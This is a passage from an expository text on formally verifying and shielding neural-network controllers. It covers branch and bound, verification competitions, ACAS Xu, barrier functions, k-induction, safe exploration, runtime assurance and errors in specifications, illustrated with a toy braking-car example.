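The other way is to split the starting region and check each piece separately. If we cut [1, 2] into four equal pieces, we can prove even with plain intervals that x stays at 0 or above for two steps. Three steps take 13 pieces, four take 40 and ten take 29,524, because each extra step roughly triples the number. This example has only one state variable and one neuron. The computation needed is small for a single decision but grows quickly with the length of the run.

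Programs therefore combine the two methods in a procedure called branch and bound. It computes bounds, discards the pieces that the bounds show are safe, splits the rest and repeats. A split can divide the range of an input or separate the cases where a neuron is on and off.

### Searching for a counterexample

An engineer can write the network, the environment and the failure condition as equations and inequalities, then use a solver to search for values that satisfy all of them. Any values it finds describe a run that fails. If the solver proves that none exist, the policy is safe within the horizon.

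For two steps of the example, the solver searches for a starting x in [1, 2] that ends below 0. It checks the cases where the neuron is on and off at each step. The neuron can't be off at the first step because x is at least 1, and it can't be off at the second because the state is then at least 0.5. With the neuron on at both steps, the final state is 0.25x, which is at least 0.25. No case produces a failure, so the proof is complete.

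Landers and Doryab distinguish soundness from completeness in verification methods. A sound method proves only true statements, and a complete method always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but not complete, while solvers can be both.

Complete verification is slow because each ReLU neuron has two cases, so a network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Checking t consecutive decisions requires t copies of the network, which raises the worst case to 2ᵗⁿ. For a network with 300 neurons, that is about 10⁹⁰ combinations for one decision and 10⁹⁰³ for ten. Real programs examine far fewer, because most neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small region. But the exponent still grows with every decision, which is the main reason closed-loop verification lags behind.

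Finding exactly which inputs lead to a forbidden action, rather than just whether any do, can take a long time even for a single decision. In a comparison by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds (about an hour and three-quarters) to map the region of such inputs for a network that gives aircraft vertical collision-avoidance advice. An approximate method took 0.3 seconds and found 90.5% of the region, with an error of 0.06%. The approximate map is useful for debugging because it shows where the policy needs more training, but it can't support a safety proof because it leaves out nearly a tenth of the dangerous inputs.

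### How good the single-decision tools are

Developers of these programs compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) covers 13 programs and 3,373 problems in the main track. Many of the problems come from image classification rather than control, but they also consist of a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A program gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

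| Tool | Place | Problems solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 (94%) | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 (92%) | none listed |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 (79%) | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 (78%) | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 (46%) | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds once, without splitting. The leading tools solve twice as many problems, so their additional techniques do help. Vibecheck is a new tool that its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It scored within 3% of the winner.

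The wrong answers show that verifiers can have bugs. Anyone can detect a false counterexample by running the network on it and checking the output, but the organisers normally notice a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. To help catch false proofs, one benchmark consists of logic puzzles with known answers, and another includes counterexamples that ordinary searches have trouble finding. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

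Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and different hardware can round them differently. An input close to the boundary of a condition might violate it on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organisers fixed a reference version of the software to make their judgements repeatable, but a robot's own processor may still round differently. A designer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter condition than the one that matters.

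### ACAS Xu

The best-known problems in the competition come from ACAS Xu, a system that gives an aircraft turning instructions to avoid a collision. Researchers trained 45 networks for it, each with 300 neurons, five inputs describing the encounter and five outputs that score the possible instructions. Each of the ten standard properties concerns a single decision. Researchers check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. When the original researchers first checked them, a problem took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

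None of these properties rules out a collision. In 2022, Bak and Tran checked for collisions directly by analysing the closed loop. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately, and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favoured the system. They divided the states into small cells and worked backwards from collisions. Where this failed to prove safety, they used smaller cells, until they found encounters in which the original networks also led to a collision. They concluded that the networks, which came from an early prototype, were unsafe. By then, researchers had been using these networks to test verification methods for about five years.

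A competition for closed-loop tools includes a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an encounter in which an aircraft descends towards another that is 129 to 133 feet below it and 25 seconds away horizontally. Failure means coming within 100 feet vertically at any of the next ten seconds. Each instruction leaves the pilot some choice of how hard to accelerate, so the tools checked both the middle choice and the worst one.

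| Initial descent (feet per second) | Pilot makes the middle choice | Pilot makes the worst choice |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved safe | proved safe |
| 22.5 | proved safe | fails |
| 25.5 | fails | fails |
| 28.5 | fails | fails |

The lower two rows are poor evidence against the networks because they include irrecoverable starting states, from which no policy could have passed. The strongest climb that any instruction permits accelerates the aircraft upward at a third of the acceleration due to gravity. If an aircraft descends at 25.5 feet per second from 129 feet above the intruder and immediately pulls up that hard, the gap is still only 99.5 feet two seconds later. At 28.5 feet per second, the gap becomes too small from every starting height in the test. At 22.5 feet per second, the strongest climb would have kept the gap above 105 feet, so the networks' advice is partly responsible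 for the failure there.

The failure condition also covers more than near-collisions, because it ignores horizontal distance and the aircraft are still 15 seconds apart after ten seconds. A verifier's counterexample needs as much scrutiny as a proof, since the fault may lie in the starting states or the failure condition rather than the policy.

### Closed-loop results in 2026

Four tools took part in this closed-loop competition, which had 12 test problems. Most of the controllers imitate a conventional controller. Sasaki and colleagues describe only two problems as using reinforcement learning, one with a spacecraft that docks and one with a robot that drives around an obstacle. For both kinds of controller, the tools bound the network's output with methods like those above and use separate methods to enclose the continuous motion between decisions.

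The table gives results for three of the tools.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 s | proved in 3.2 s | proved in 2.9 s | proved in 0.5 s |
| Drone reaches and holds a height, 5 s | proved in 33 s | proved in 3,466 s | undecided |
| Two-link pendulum stays within limits, 1 s | undecided | proved in 67 s | proved in 825 s |
| Spacecraft obeys a speed limit, 40 s | undecided | no result | undecided |

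No verification tool is best on every problem. CORA was a hundred times faster than CROWN-Reach on the drone but couldn't reach a result on the pendulum. CROWN-Reach was slow on the drone because it split the starting region into 1,024 boxes. It is probably worth trying several tools before concluding that a new controller can't be verified.

The spacecraft starts 99 to 150 metres from its target, and its speed limit rises with distance. It seems to obey the limit in simulation, but nobody has proved that it always does. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved formula for the speed limit. The starting states probably contribute too. At the nearest starting point, the limit is 0.403 metres per second and the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396, so even a tiny over-approximation overlaps the failure set. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of starting speeds,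 they proved in 7 seconds that the spacecraft obeys the limit.

In another problem, the verdict depends on the environment model. A pendulum must stay within a certain range of angles from half a second onwards. Three tools proved that the controller achieves this if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that update continuously, and it found a run that fails under that assumption. Both results can be correct because they apply to different closed loops.

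The networks in this competition have at most about a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The largest network in the single-decision competition has 138 million parameters. The closed-loop tools settled almost the same problems in 2026 as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

### Proofs with no time limit

All these closed-loop results cover a fixed number of seconds. To prove that a policy won't fail however long it runs, we need an argument that doesn't require following the run step by step.

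The simplest such argument uses an invariant, a set that the closed loop never leaves once it is inside. If the invariant contains every starting state and no failures, the policy is safe forever. In the one-neuron example, [0, 2] is an invariant because halving any number in it gives another number in it. Checking this only requires bounding the next state. Plain intervals give [−1, 2], which extends outside the invariant, but a linear relaxation gives [0, 1], which lies inside it and completes the proof.

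For the cautious braking car, the set of states with d at least 0 and v at most 1 is an invariant. The car moves at most one cell when there are free cells left, and brakes when there are none. The same proof works whether the car starts eight cells from the wall or eight million.

The failure condition alone often doesn't give an invariant. "d is at least 0" is true at every step of the cautious car's run, but it also includes the state (0, 2), from which the car crashes. An invariant needs an extra condition on v to exclude such states. Finding such conditions can be very hard for a system with twelve variables and a neural network.

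### Barrier functions

A barrier function B describes an invariant with a formula. B must be positive in every failure state and zero or negative in every starting state, and the closed loop must never move from a state where B is zero or negative to one where it is positive. Together, these conditions ensure that no run can reach a failure.

For a car that always brakes, the following function works:

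B(d, v) = v(v − 1)/2 − d

It is positive on failures, because v(v − 1)/2 is never negative and d is below 0. To see that it never increases, take a car with speed v of at least 1. Braking changes the speed to v − 1, and the car then moves v − 1 cells. The new value is

(v − 1)(v − 2)/2 − (d − (v − 1)) = v(v − 1)/2 − d

which is the old value. A stationary car stays where it is, so B doesn't change then either. From (5, 2), B is −4 at every step until the car stops, so it can't crash. From (2, 3), B starts at +1 and the function proves nothing, which is right because that car is doomed. This B is the safety value function from the backward calculation with its sign reversed.

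The same formula works for the cautious policy if that policy brakes at any speed above 1. B rises from −8 to −7 when the car sets off, but it never becomes positive. For the hurried policy, B jumps from −4 at (5, 2) to +1 at (2, 3), so the check fails at the step where the policy makes its fatal mistake.

For more complicated systems, researchers train a second network to serve as B and then verify that it meets the three conditions. This reduces a question about unlimited time to a question about one step, which suits tools that check single decisions. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 problems of this kind, for systems with two to six state variables. However, the tool has to check the whole state space instead of a small region around one input. A failed check doesn't show that the policy is unsafe, because a different B might have worked.

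### k-induction

Another method avoids the need to invent an invariant. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, describe it as an extension of bounded model checking, which uses k copies of the system to check whether a failure is reachable within k steps. A proof by k-induction has two parts:

1. No run from a starting state fails in its first k states.
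2. If any k consecutive states of the closed loop are free of failures, the next one is too, even if the sequence begins in a state that no real run reaches.

Suppose again that the cautious policy brakes whenever the speed is above 1. With k = 1, the second part fails because (0, 2) is not a failure but leads to (−1, 1). With k = 2, it fails because of the sequence (2, 3), (0, 2), (−1, 1). With k = 3, it succeeds, because a longer sequence would need a state that leads to (2, 3), and this policy never produces a speed of 3. The first three states from the start are (8, 0), (7, 1) and (6, 1), none of which is a failure, so the car is safe forever, and we can prove this without having to come up with the condition on v.

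The method doesn't always work. If the policy kept a car at speed 2 instead of braking, the car could start at (100, 2) and roll towards the wall for 50 steps before crashing. A car starting further away would take even longer to crash, so no value of k would work, even though the real car never reaches speed 2. Each increase in k also adds another copy of the network to the problem, which requires more computation.

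### Training a policy that is easier to verify

Most verification begins after training has finished. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, put the verifier inside the training loop instead:

1. Train a policy by an ordinary safe reinforcement learning method, and divide the starting region into small boxes.
2. Use α,β-CROWN to bound where each box could end up after one step.
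3. If a bound overlaps the failure set, add a penalty for the overlap and keep training until it disappears or a limit on attempts runs out.
4. Store the boxes whose bounds came close to failure and keep including them, so that later training doesn't undo the progress.
5. Repeat for two steps, three steps and so on, up to the chosen horizon.

For an obstacle between positions a and b, the penalty is max(high − a, 0) × max(b − low, 0), where low and high are the verifier's bounds on the vehicle's position. The penalty is zero only when the range between the bounds does not overlap the obstacle. A policy that avoids the obstacle can still be penalised if the bounds are too loose, so training also favours policies that the verifier can analyse accurately.

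If some boxes remain unverified at the end, the method keeps the policy for the verified boxes and trains another policy for the rest. This is much easier than finding one policy that is provably safe from every box.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two driving tasks and three drone tasks, including one with moving obstacles. It proved safety over horizons up to ten times as long as the best of five other methods did. The policies also had no failures in tests that continued beyond the proved horizon. However, the proof covers only the first K steps, and it treats a neural network as an exact model of how the vehicle moves. If the network is inaccurate, the proof may not hold for the real vehicle.

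Results for the obstacle-avoiding robot in the closed-loop competition are independent evidence that the training method affects how hard a controller is to verify. The robot has two controllers of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of possible states instead of single points. CORA verified the ordinary controller in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, respectively, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

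A designer can also simplify the problem. Mandal and colleagues worked on the same spacecraft task that the competition tools could not solve. They cut the network's hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20, switched to ReLU neurons, replaced the curved speed limit with straight-line bounds, and reduced the starting distance from 150 metres to 5. They then trained a barrier-type function together with the controller and proved that the controller behaves safely. For liveness, they used k-induction to show that the spacecraft keeps getting closer to its target. Several other reachability methods failed on this task. The proof covers only the last 5 metres of the approach, and work on larger starting distances was still under way.

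### Policies with memory, teams and transformers

Nearly all the results above are for policies that choose actions from the current state alone. Many reinforcement learning agents can't observe the whole state, so they use recurrent networks, which keep a memory, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. Their actions therefore also depend on earlier observations. For example, a driving policy might brake at a crossing that looks empty because it detected a child there two seconds earlier.

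Verifying a policy with memory requires knowing which hidden states can occur together with which inputs. Marzari and colleagues explain that existing methods usually include combinations that can't occur. For example, they might combine the memory of an empty street with a view that can only follow after a child has appeared, and report a failure that could never happen. Working out exactly which hidden states are dangerous is at least as hard as finding every dangerous input of an ordinary network. Earlier methods either reduce the memory to a small number of discrete states or assume that the environment's behaviour is known, and both become impractical as the memory or the horizon grows.

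With several agents, the number of joint states grows exponentially with the size of the team. One proposal is to verify each agent separately and count the team as safe if every agent passes. The checks can run in parallel, which makes this fast, but they can miss failures caused by interactions between agents. Suppose two robots both follow the rule "enter a doorway only if it is empty". Each passes its check, but if they arrive at the same moment, both enter and collide. Marzari and colleagues do not establish when separate checks are enough.

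The attention mechanism in transformers, the networks behind language models, multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and uses softmax, a function with no straight pieces. The case-by-case treatment of ReLU neurons therefore doesn't apply, and linear bounds tend to be looser. Transformers can also take in histories of varying length, which makes the input region harder to define.

The single-decision competition includes transformers, but only very small ones. Its image classification benchmark uses two models with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The property to check is that changing each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 of the full range doesn't change the label. The benchmark's designers made the models shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component because ordinary transformers were too hard to verify.

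## Keeping an agent in safe states while it learns and acts

A proof that a policy is safe applies only to the network weights that the verifier checked. If the agent keeps learning, its weights change, and a different action in a single state can make the policy unsafe. For example, if an update makes the cautious braking car hold its speed at (0, 1) instead of braking, the car hits the wall on the next step.

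In theory, an engineer could repeat the proof after every update. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) used about 40,000 rounds of updates to train one agent to steady a simulated drone. At the speeds CORA achieved on the obstacle-avoiding robot, 40,000 proofs would take between one day and six months. Anderson and colleagues call it computationally infeasible to verify neural networks repeatedly during learning.

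Trial and error causes a more basic problem, because many learning algorithms pick a random action some of the time to find out what it does. Suppose the cautious car has parked at (0, 0) and picks one of its three actions at random on 10% of steps. One of the three drives it into the wall, so it has about a 97% chance of crashing within 100 steps, even though its policy is flawless. If the agent must avoid failure from the first step, it can't explore like this.

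### Going only where there is a way back

Most exploration algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They proposed that an agent should explore only in ways that let it return home whenever someone recalls it. Let s₀ be the home state and s_T the agent's state at the moment of recall. An exploration policy is acceptable if some return policy satisfies

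E[ probability that the return policy gets from s_T back to s₀ ] ≥ δ

The average covers where the agent might be when it is recalled and its uncertainty about how the environment works. The designer chooses δ, the required probability of getting home.

The same return policy has to work for every version of the environment that the agent considers possible, up to the permitted risk. Suppose the agent knows that one of two passages leads home and the other is a trap, but not which is which. A safe way back certainly exists, but the agent has only an even chance of choosing it.

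Planning with an average environment is also unsafe. For example, a door on the way home might be either permanently locked or permanently unlocked, with equal probability. An agent that averages the two treats each push as having a 50% chance of success and concludes that it will get through eventually, when there is a 50% chance that it never will. Moldovan and Abbeel criticise several earlier methods for ignoring this kind of uncertainty, including the one that Hans and colleagues tested on the gas turbine.

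They also show that a list of safe states can't always express the condition. Suppose δ is 0.8 and a bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing at each crossing, which would leave a robot unable to return. The probability of completing one round trip is 0.81, but for two it is 0.66, so the far bank is acceptable only on the first visit. The designer could add the number of crossings to the state, as with the countdown in the gearbox example.

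Deciding whether any acceptable policy exists is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that is quick to compute. It still guarantees the required probability of return, but it rules out some acceptable exploration. Their method could handle grids of up to 50 × 100 cells.

### A safe set that grows

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, simplified the problem so that a set of states is enough. Their agent knows exactly where each action leads, but it doesn't know in advance which states are safe. It does know that the safety margin h changes gradually, by at most L per unit of distance. If the agent has measured h at s, it can therefore conclude that another state s′ is safe whenever

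h(s) − L · dist(s, s′) ≥ 0

The agent may visit a new state only if a measurement shows that the state is safe, the agent can reach it in one step from the states it has already cleared, and the agent can return to those states through states that are also known to be safe.

For example, a rover might explore six cells, with A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F below them. It can drive both ways between A and B, B and C, C and F, and E and F. It can drop from A to D and from B to E, but it can't climb back up either drop, and there is no way out of D. Let L be 1, and suppose the rover measures a margin of exactly 1 in each of the top cells. Each measurement then clears the neighbouring cells.

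| Cells measured | Known to be safe | Rover may visit | Reason for leaving out the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, D | A, B | D has no way out |
| A, B | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C | D has no way out; E's only way out is through F, which might be unsafe |
| A, B, C | all six | A, B, C, E, F | D has no way out |

Cell E is safe and within reach after the second measurement, but the rover has to wait to enter it until it has information about F. Without the return condition, the rover could have dropped into D on its first move, which would have ended its exploration even though no failure had occurred.

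Real measurements contain noise, so Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, estimates the margin with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of likely values at every point. SafeMDP uses the low end of the range to decide what is safe. It considers the cells where a high measurement could enlarge the safe set and sends the agent to the one with the widest range. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores nearly everything it can safely reach.

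In a test of SafeMDP, a simulated rover explored a height map of a 120 × 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could be damaged on slopes steeper than 30°, and the area included a crater that it could enter but not leave. In 525 measurements, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that did not require the rover to be able to return soon got stuck. Random exploration attempted an unsafe climb. Another version measured the most uncertain safe places, whether or not they could enlarge the safe set, and explored only a small part of the area.

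However, the proof doesn't cover this test, because it requires wide ranges that would have made the rover very cautious. The team used narrower ones that extend about 1.4 standard deviations each way. Under the model's own assumptions, the true value falls below such a range about 8% of the time. The team also tuned the model's settings to this task. The rover had some margin for error, because it treated any slope above 25° as unsafe. A more serious problem is that the agent has to assume a value for L before exploring. If the ground falls away faster than the model allows, the rover can drive over a cliff it has classified as safe.

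### Shields before and after the choice

If the designer already knows the failure condition and how the environment can respond to each action, the agent doesn't have to discover the safe region for itself. The designer can compute the viable states in advance and let the agent learn by any method inside them. A shield enforces the boundary. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, describe two places to put one:

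- A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses.
- A post-shield checks the action that the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe.

In the braking problem, suppose the car is at (3, 2).

| Action | Next state | Already a failure? | Viable? | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | (0, 3) | no | no | blocks it |
| Hold speed | (1, 2) | no | yes | allows it |
| Brake | (2, 1) | no | yes | allows it |

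A pre-shield would allow the agent only "hold" and "brake". A post-shield would let the agent choose "accelerate" and then replace it with "hold" or "brake". If the car holds its speed, it reaches (1, 2), where only braking keeps it from hitting the wall, so the shield allows only "brake".

A shield also prevents learning from invalidating a safety proof. Anderson and colleagues' system, REVEL, combines a neural network with a simple backup controller and an invariant for that controller. It uses the network's action if every state that could follow lies inside the invariant, and the backup's action otherwise. The proof covers only the backup and the invariant, so it still holds when the network changes.

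A fixed shield can restrict a good network more than necessary, so REVEL also improves the shield. It periodically trains a new backup controller to imitate the current combination of network and backup, and proves the new controller safe before using it. The proof is feasible because the backup consists of a few linear rules, which are much easier to verify than a network.

### Handing over too late

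A shield is only useful if it acts while the agent can still avoid failure. Aerospace engineers often let an experimental controller fly an aircraft and switch to a trusted backup when failure is near. A common rule is to simulate the experimental controller for a short time and switch if the simulation reaches a failure. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-state counterexample to this rule. The backup could stay in the starting state forever. The experimental controller moves to a second state, which isn't a failure, but from there both controllers lead to one. A rule that simulates only one step ahead therefore allows the move.

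The hurried braking policy shows the same fault. With a one-step check, the backup takes over at (0, 2), where the next state would be a failure. The backup then brakes, as the hurried policy would have, and the car crashes at (−1, 1).

A longer lookahead helps in a particular system, but no fixed length is enough for every system. Simulating three steps would save the small car, because the simulation would show the crash while the car is still at (5, 2). For a full-sized car that travels towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², a one-second simulation shows no crash until the wall is 20 m away. Even if the car brakes fully from there, it hits the wall at about 14 m/s. A two-second simulation would be just enough on a dry road, but on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3 the car would still hit the wall at about 13 m/s. Miller and colleagues note that any longer lookahead also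 fails if the path between the fatal move and the failure is long enough.

Their remedy is to switch to the backup controller at the edge of a recoverable set, a set of failure-free states that the backup never leaves once inside. If the experimental controller acts only when the next state lies in this set, the backup can always take over in time. When the backup is full braking, the largest recoverable set for the small car contains every viable state.

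A poor backup makes the set smaller. If the backup could only hold the car's speed, the set would contain only parked cars, so the car would never be allowed to move. Similarly, in Miller and colleagues' second counterexample, the experimental controller always returns safely to the starting state by itself, but the backup would fail on the way. So the rule never uses the experimental controller, although using it all the time would be safe.

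To avoid this waste, they trained a neural network to decide when to switch. The network receives a reward for using the experimental controller and a penalty for failure that is large enough to make every optimal switching policy safe, if a safe one exists. In a simulation of aircraft flying close together among obstacles, the network used the experimental controller 89% of the time, compared with 48% for a rule based on reachable sets. It did worse than the rule with ground vehicles and an obstacle, using the experimental controller 52.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the rule.

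Neither method failed in 100 random trials of each scenario, which shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. As with the large crash penalty in *Safe Value Functions*, the theorem covers only optimal policies. The reachability rule had no guarantee in most scenarios either, because recoverable sets are hard to compute and the team usually checked only for failures.

### Violations and reward by method

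Krasowski and colleagues compared three kinds of shield that use the same set of safe states. Masking is a pre-shield, while replacement and projection are post-shields. Replacement substitutes a safe action, such as a random one or a fixed backup, and projection substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

The table shows results for finished policies on the drone task. TD3 and PPO are widely used learning algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better. Replacement here means substituting a random safe action.

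| Algorithm | Violation rate without shield | Reward without shield | Reward with replacement | Reward with projection | Reward with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

The violation rate was 0.00 with every shield, as the theory predicts, because the shield's model allowed for every disturbance the simulator could produce. This shows that the shields worked as designed, but it isn't evidence of how they would perform on a real drone in real wind.

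In the first two rows, the shields greatly increased the reward. The reward depends on staying near a target position, so a drone that leaves the safe region also does badly at its task. In the third row, the unshielded policy was already safe in these tests, so projection and masking only lowered its reward. But these figures don't include training, when the unshielded algorithms did violate the safety conditions. A real drone might not have survived those violations.

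Replacement gave the highest reward on average across five algorithms. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left it with no solution. It also tends to produce actions at the edge of the safe set, which leaves the agent fewer safe actions at the next step.

Results also depend on which action the agent learns from when a post-shield overrides its choice. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action the shield carried out. This worked badly for PPO with continuous actions and replacement, and the shield had to intervene in 86% of the trained policy's steps. When the agent instead learned from the action it had proposed, with a penalty for each intervention, the shield intervened in 10% of steps. PPO is designed to learn from actions that its current policy chose, but the shield chose the substitutes. TD3 can learn from any recorded action, and crediting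 the substitute worked well for it, with interventions in 7% of steps.

A policy that the shield has to correct in 86% of steps hasn't learned to fly safely, even though its record shows no violations. Removing the shield after training to save computing time would lead to violations within the first few flights.

### What a shield costs

Könighofer and colleagues show a more direct drawback in a grid where a drone delivers a package between buildings. In each cell, wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. They compare training without a shield to training with shields that allow an action only if the drone can afterwards keep its risk of crashing within 20 steps to at most 0%, 3% or 5%.

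The shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour around a building, which lowered its final reward. The other two shields allowed a little risk, and with either of them the drone took a shorter route between the buildings. Compared with flying unshielded, it stayed slightly further from the walls, learned faster and received more reward. However, it crashed more often during training than it did under the strictest shield.

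The 3% and 5% limits apply to each action, so they don't cap the risk of the whole trip, as Heck and colleagues warned. In a four-step example from the review, a shield with a 10% limit allows an action with a 10% chance of failure at every step, for a total risk of 34%.

In a second demonstration, the drone had to avoid another drone as well as the buildings. The shield assumed that the other drone was trying to hit it, so its guarantee held however the other drone moved. The shielded drone never crashed and learned in a fraction of the time, while the unshielded one reached a similar reward after many collisions. But shields don't always speed up learning. Könighofer and colleagues note that experiencing unsafe states can help an agent generalise, and a shielded agent never experiences them.

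### When the model is wrong

Agents in these tests usually lost a modest amount of reward, and some earned more. The need for an accurate model is a more serious drawback for a machine that must not fail while it learns. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for environments with billions of states, and designers can leave out variables that don't affect safety. But if the model omits a hazard or gives the wrong effect for an action, the shield can allow an action that leads directly to failure. The shield also needs an estimate of the current state with a known margin of error.

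A shield that allows every viable state is especially sensitive to such errors, because it lets the agent go up to the boundary. At (3, 2), the braking car's shield lets the car hold its speed and move to (1, 2). If the next brake command has no effect, the car moves two more cells and hits the wall.

The designer can allow for one failed brake command by requiring d to be at least v(v + 1)/2 instead of v(v − 1)/2. At (3, 2), the shield then permits only braking, because holding speed leads to (1, 2), where the new rule requires three free cells. If that brake command fails, the car still reaches (1, 2), but it can stop in time if the next two brake commands work. Tolerating each further failure makes the car drive more slowly.

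The designer must also decide what the shield does if the agent leaves the safe set anyway. Könighofer and colleagues suggest either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the action with the least risk.

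## Finding mistakes in a specification

A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. Suppose an engineer proves that the car always starts to brake at least 40 m from a wall and therefore never hits it. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs about 67 m. If it starts to brake at 40 m, it hits the wall at about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h). The proof's logic is correct, but it doesn't apply to that road because it assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s².

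*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) contains a machine-checked proof for a controller of this kind. The proof leaves the braking rate as a symbol, so the theorem holds for any value an engineer enters. In a simulated example, the car brakes at 5 m/s². The safety guarantee applies only to a car that can brake at the rate entered.

### Five kinds of mistake

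| Mistake | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing failure condition | Someone comes to harm while every signed function stays positive | The condition covers the wall but not a pedestrian in front of it |
| Condition too strict | No state is viable, or the agent never moves | A parked car counts as failing if an obstacle rolls into it |
| Empty or unrealistic starting set | The proof succeeds whatever the controller does | The car must start at rest and also at speed 3 |
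| Wrong environment model | The measured motion differs from the prediction | The road is wet and the model assumes a dry one |
| Variable that the sensors can't measure | Identical readings need different actions | Dry road and black ice look the same to the controller |

A condition that is too strict usually gets noticed because the agent doesn't do its job. A proof can succeed despite any of the other four mistakes.

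Experts also make mistakes in specifications. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, checked the following-distance formula from RSS, Mobileye's safety model, and found that it missed some collisions. The formula compares where the two vehicles come to rest, but they can also collide before then. Suppose a car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² is behind a lorry at 10 m/s that can brake at only 2 m/s². If both brake at once, each needs 25 m to stop, so the formula lets them start with no gap. But the car gains about 8.3 m on the lorry before their speeds match, so it hits the lorry if the gap is smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues added a term for cases where the rear vehicle is both faster after its reaction time and better at braking.

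Careful reading does not reliably reveal such gaps in a specification. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults whether every plan that obeyed a given temporal-logic formula would win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants could answer that the formula was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it permitted a losing plan. They got 45% right on average. Half of the formulas were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

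The participants usually approved a formula, even when it permitted a loss. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but only 13 of the 62 participants rated themselves familiar with the subject. Participants were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a specification is correct.

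### Ask for a run that passes and a run that fails

A reviewer can ask for two example runs, one that satisfies the specification and one that violates it. If no run satisfies it, the assumptions may contradict each other. In that case a safety proof succeeds trivially, because the set of reachable states R is empty and so shares no state with the set of failure states F. Finding a contradiction among many requirements can be hard. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes efficient consistency checking as an important open problem. But a single run that satisfies the specification is enough to show that the requirements can all hold at once.

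The violating run should come from the same model with the safety controller removed. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which the ordinary driving software already limits how far the car moves at each step. The car stays behind the obstacle whatever the safety controller does, so KeYmaera X proved the model safe even though the controller was faulty. Removing the controller exposes this problem, because the proof still succeeds without it. Asking only for a run that passes would have missed it, because the model has many such runs.

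Another of their models contains a subtler fault. No controller can stop for an obstacle that appears directly in front of it, so the model assumes that the obstacle is always far enough away for the car to stop. The controller checks only that the car won't pass the obstacle within the next second. Suppose the car is at rest 1 m from the obstacle, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and can count on braking at 3 m/s²:

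1. At full acceleration the car would cover exactly 1 m in a second, so the controller lets it accelerate.
2. It accelerates at 1.8 m/s². A second later it is 0.1 m from the obstacle, travelling at 1.8 m/s, and it needs 0.54 m to stop.
3. The model now applies its assumption again. The obstacle must be at least 0.54 m away, so it moves.

A real obstacle would stay where it was, and the car would hit it. KeYmaera X proved this controller safe too, because the model contains no run in which the obstacle stays where it is.

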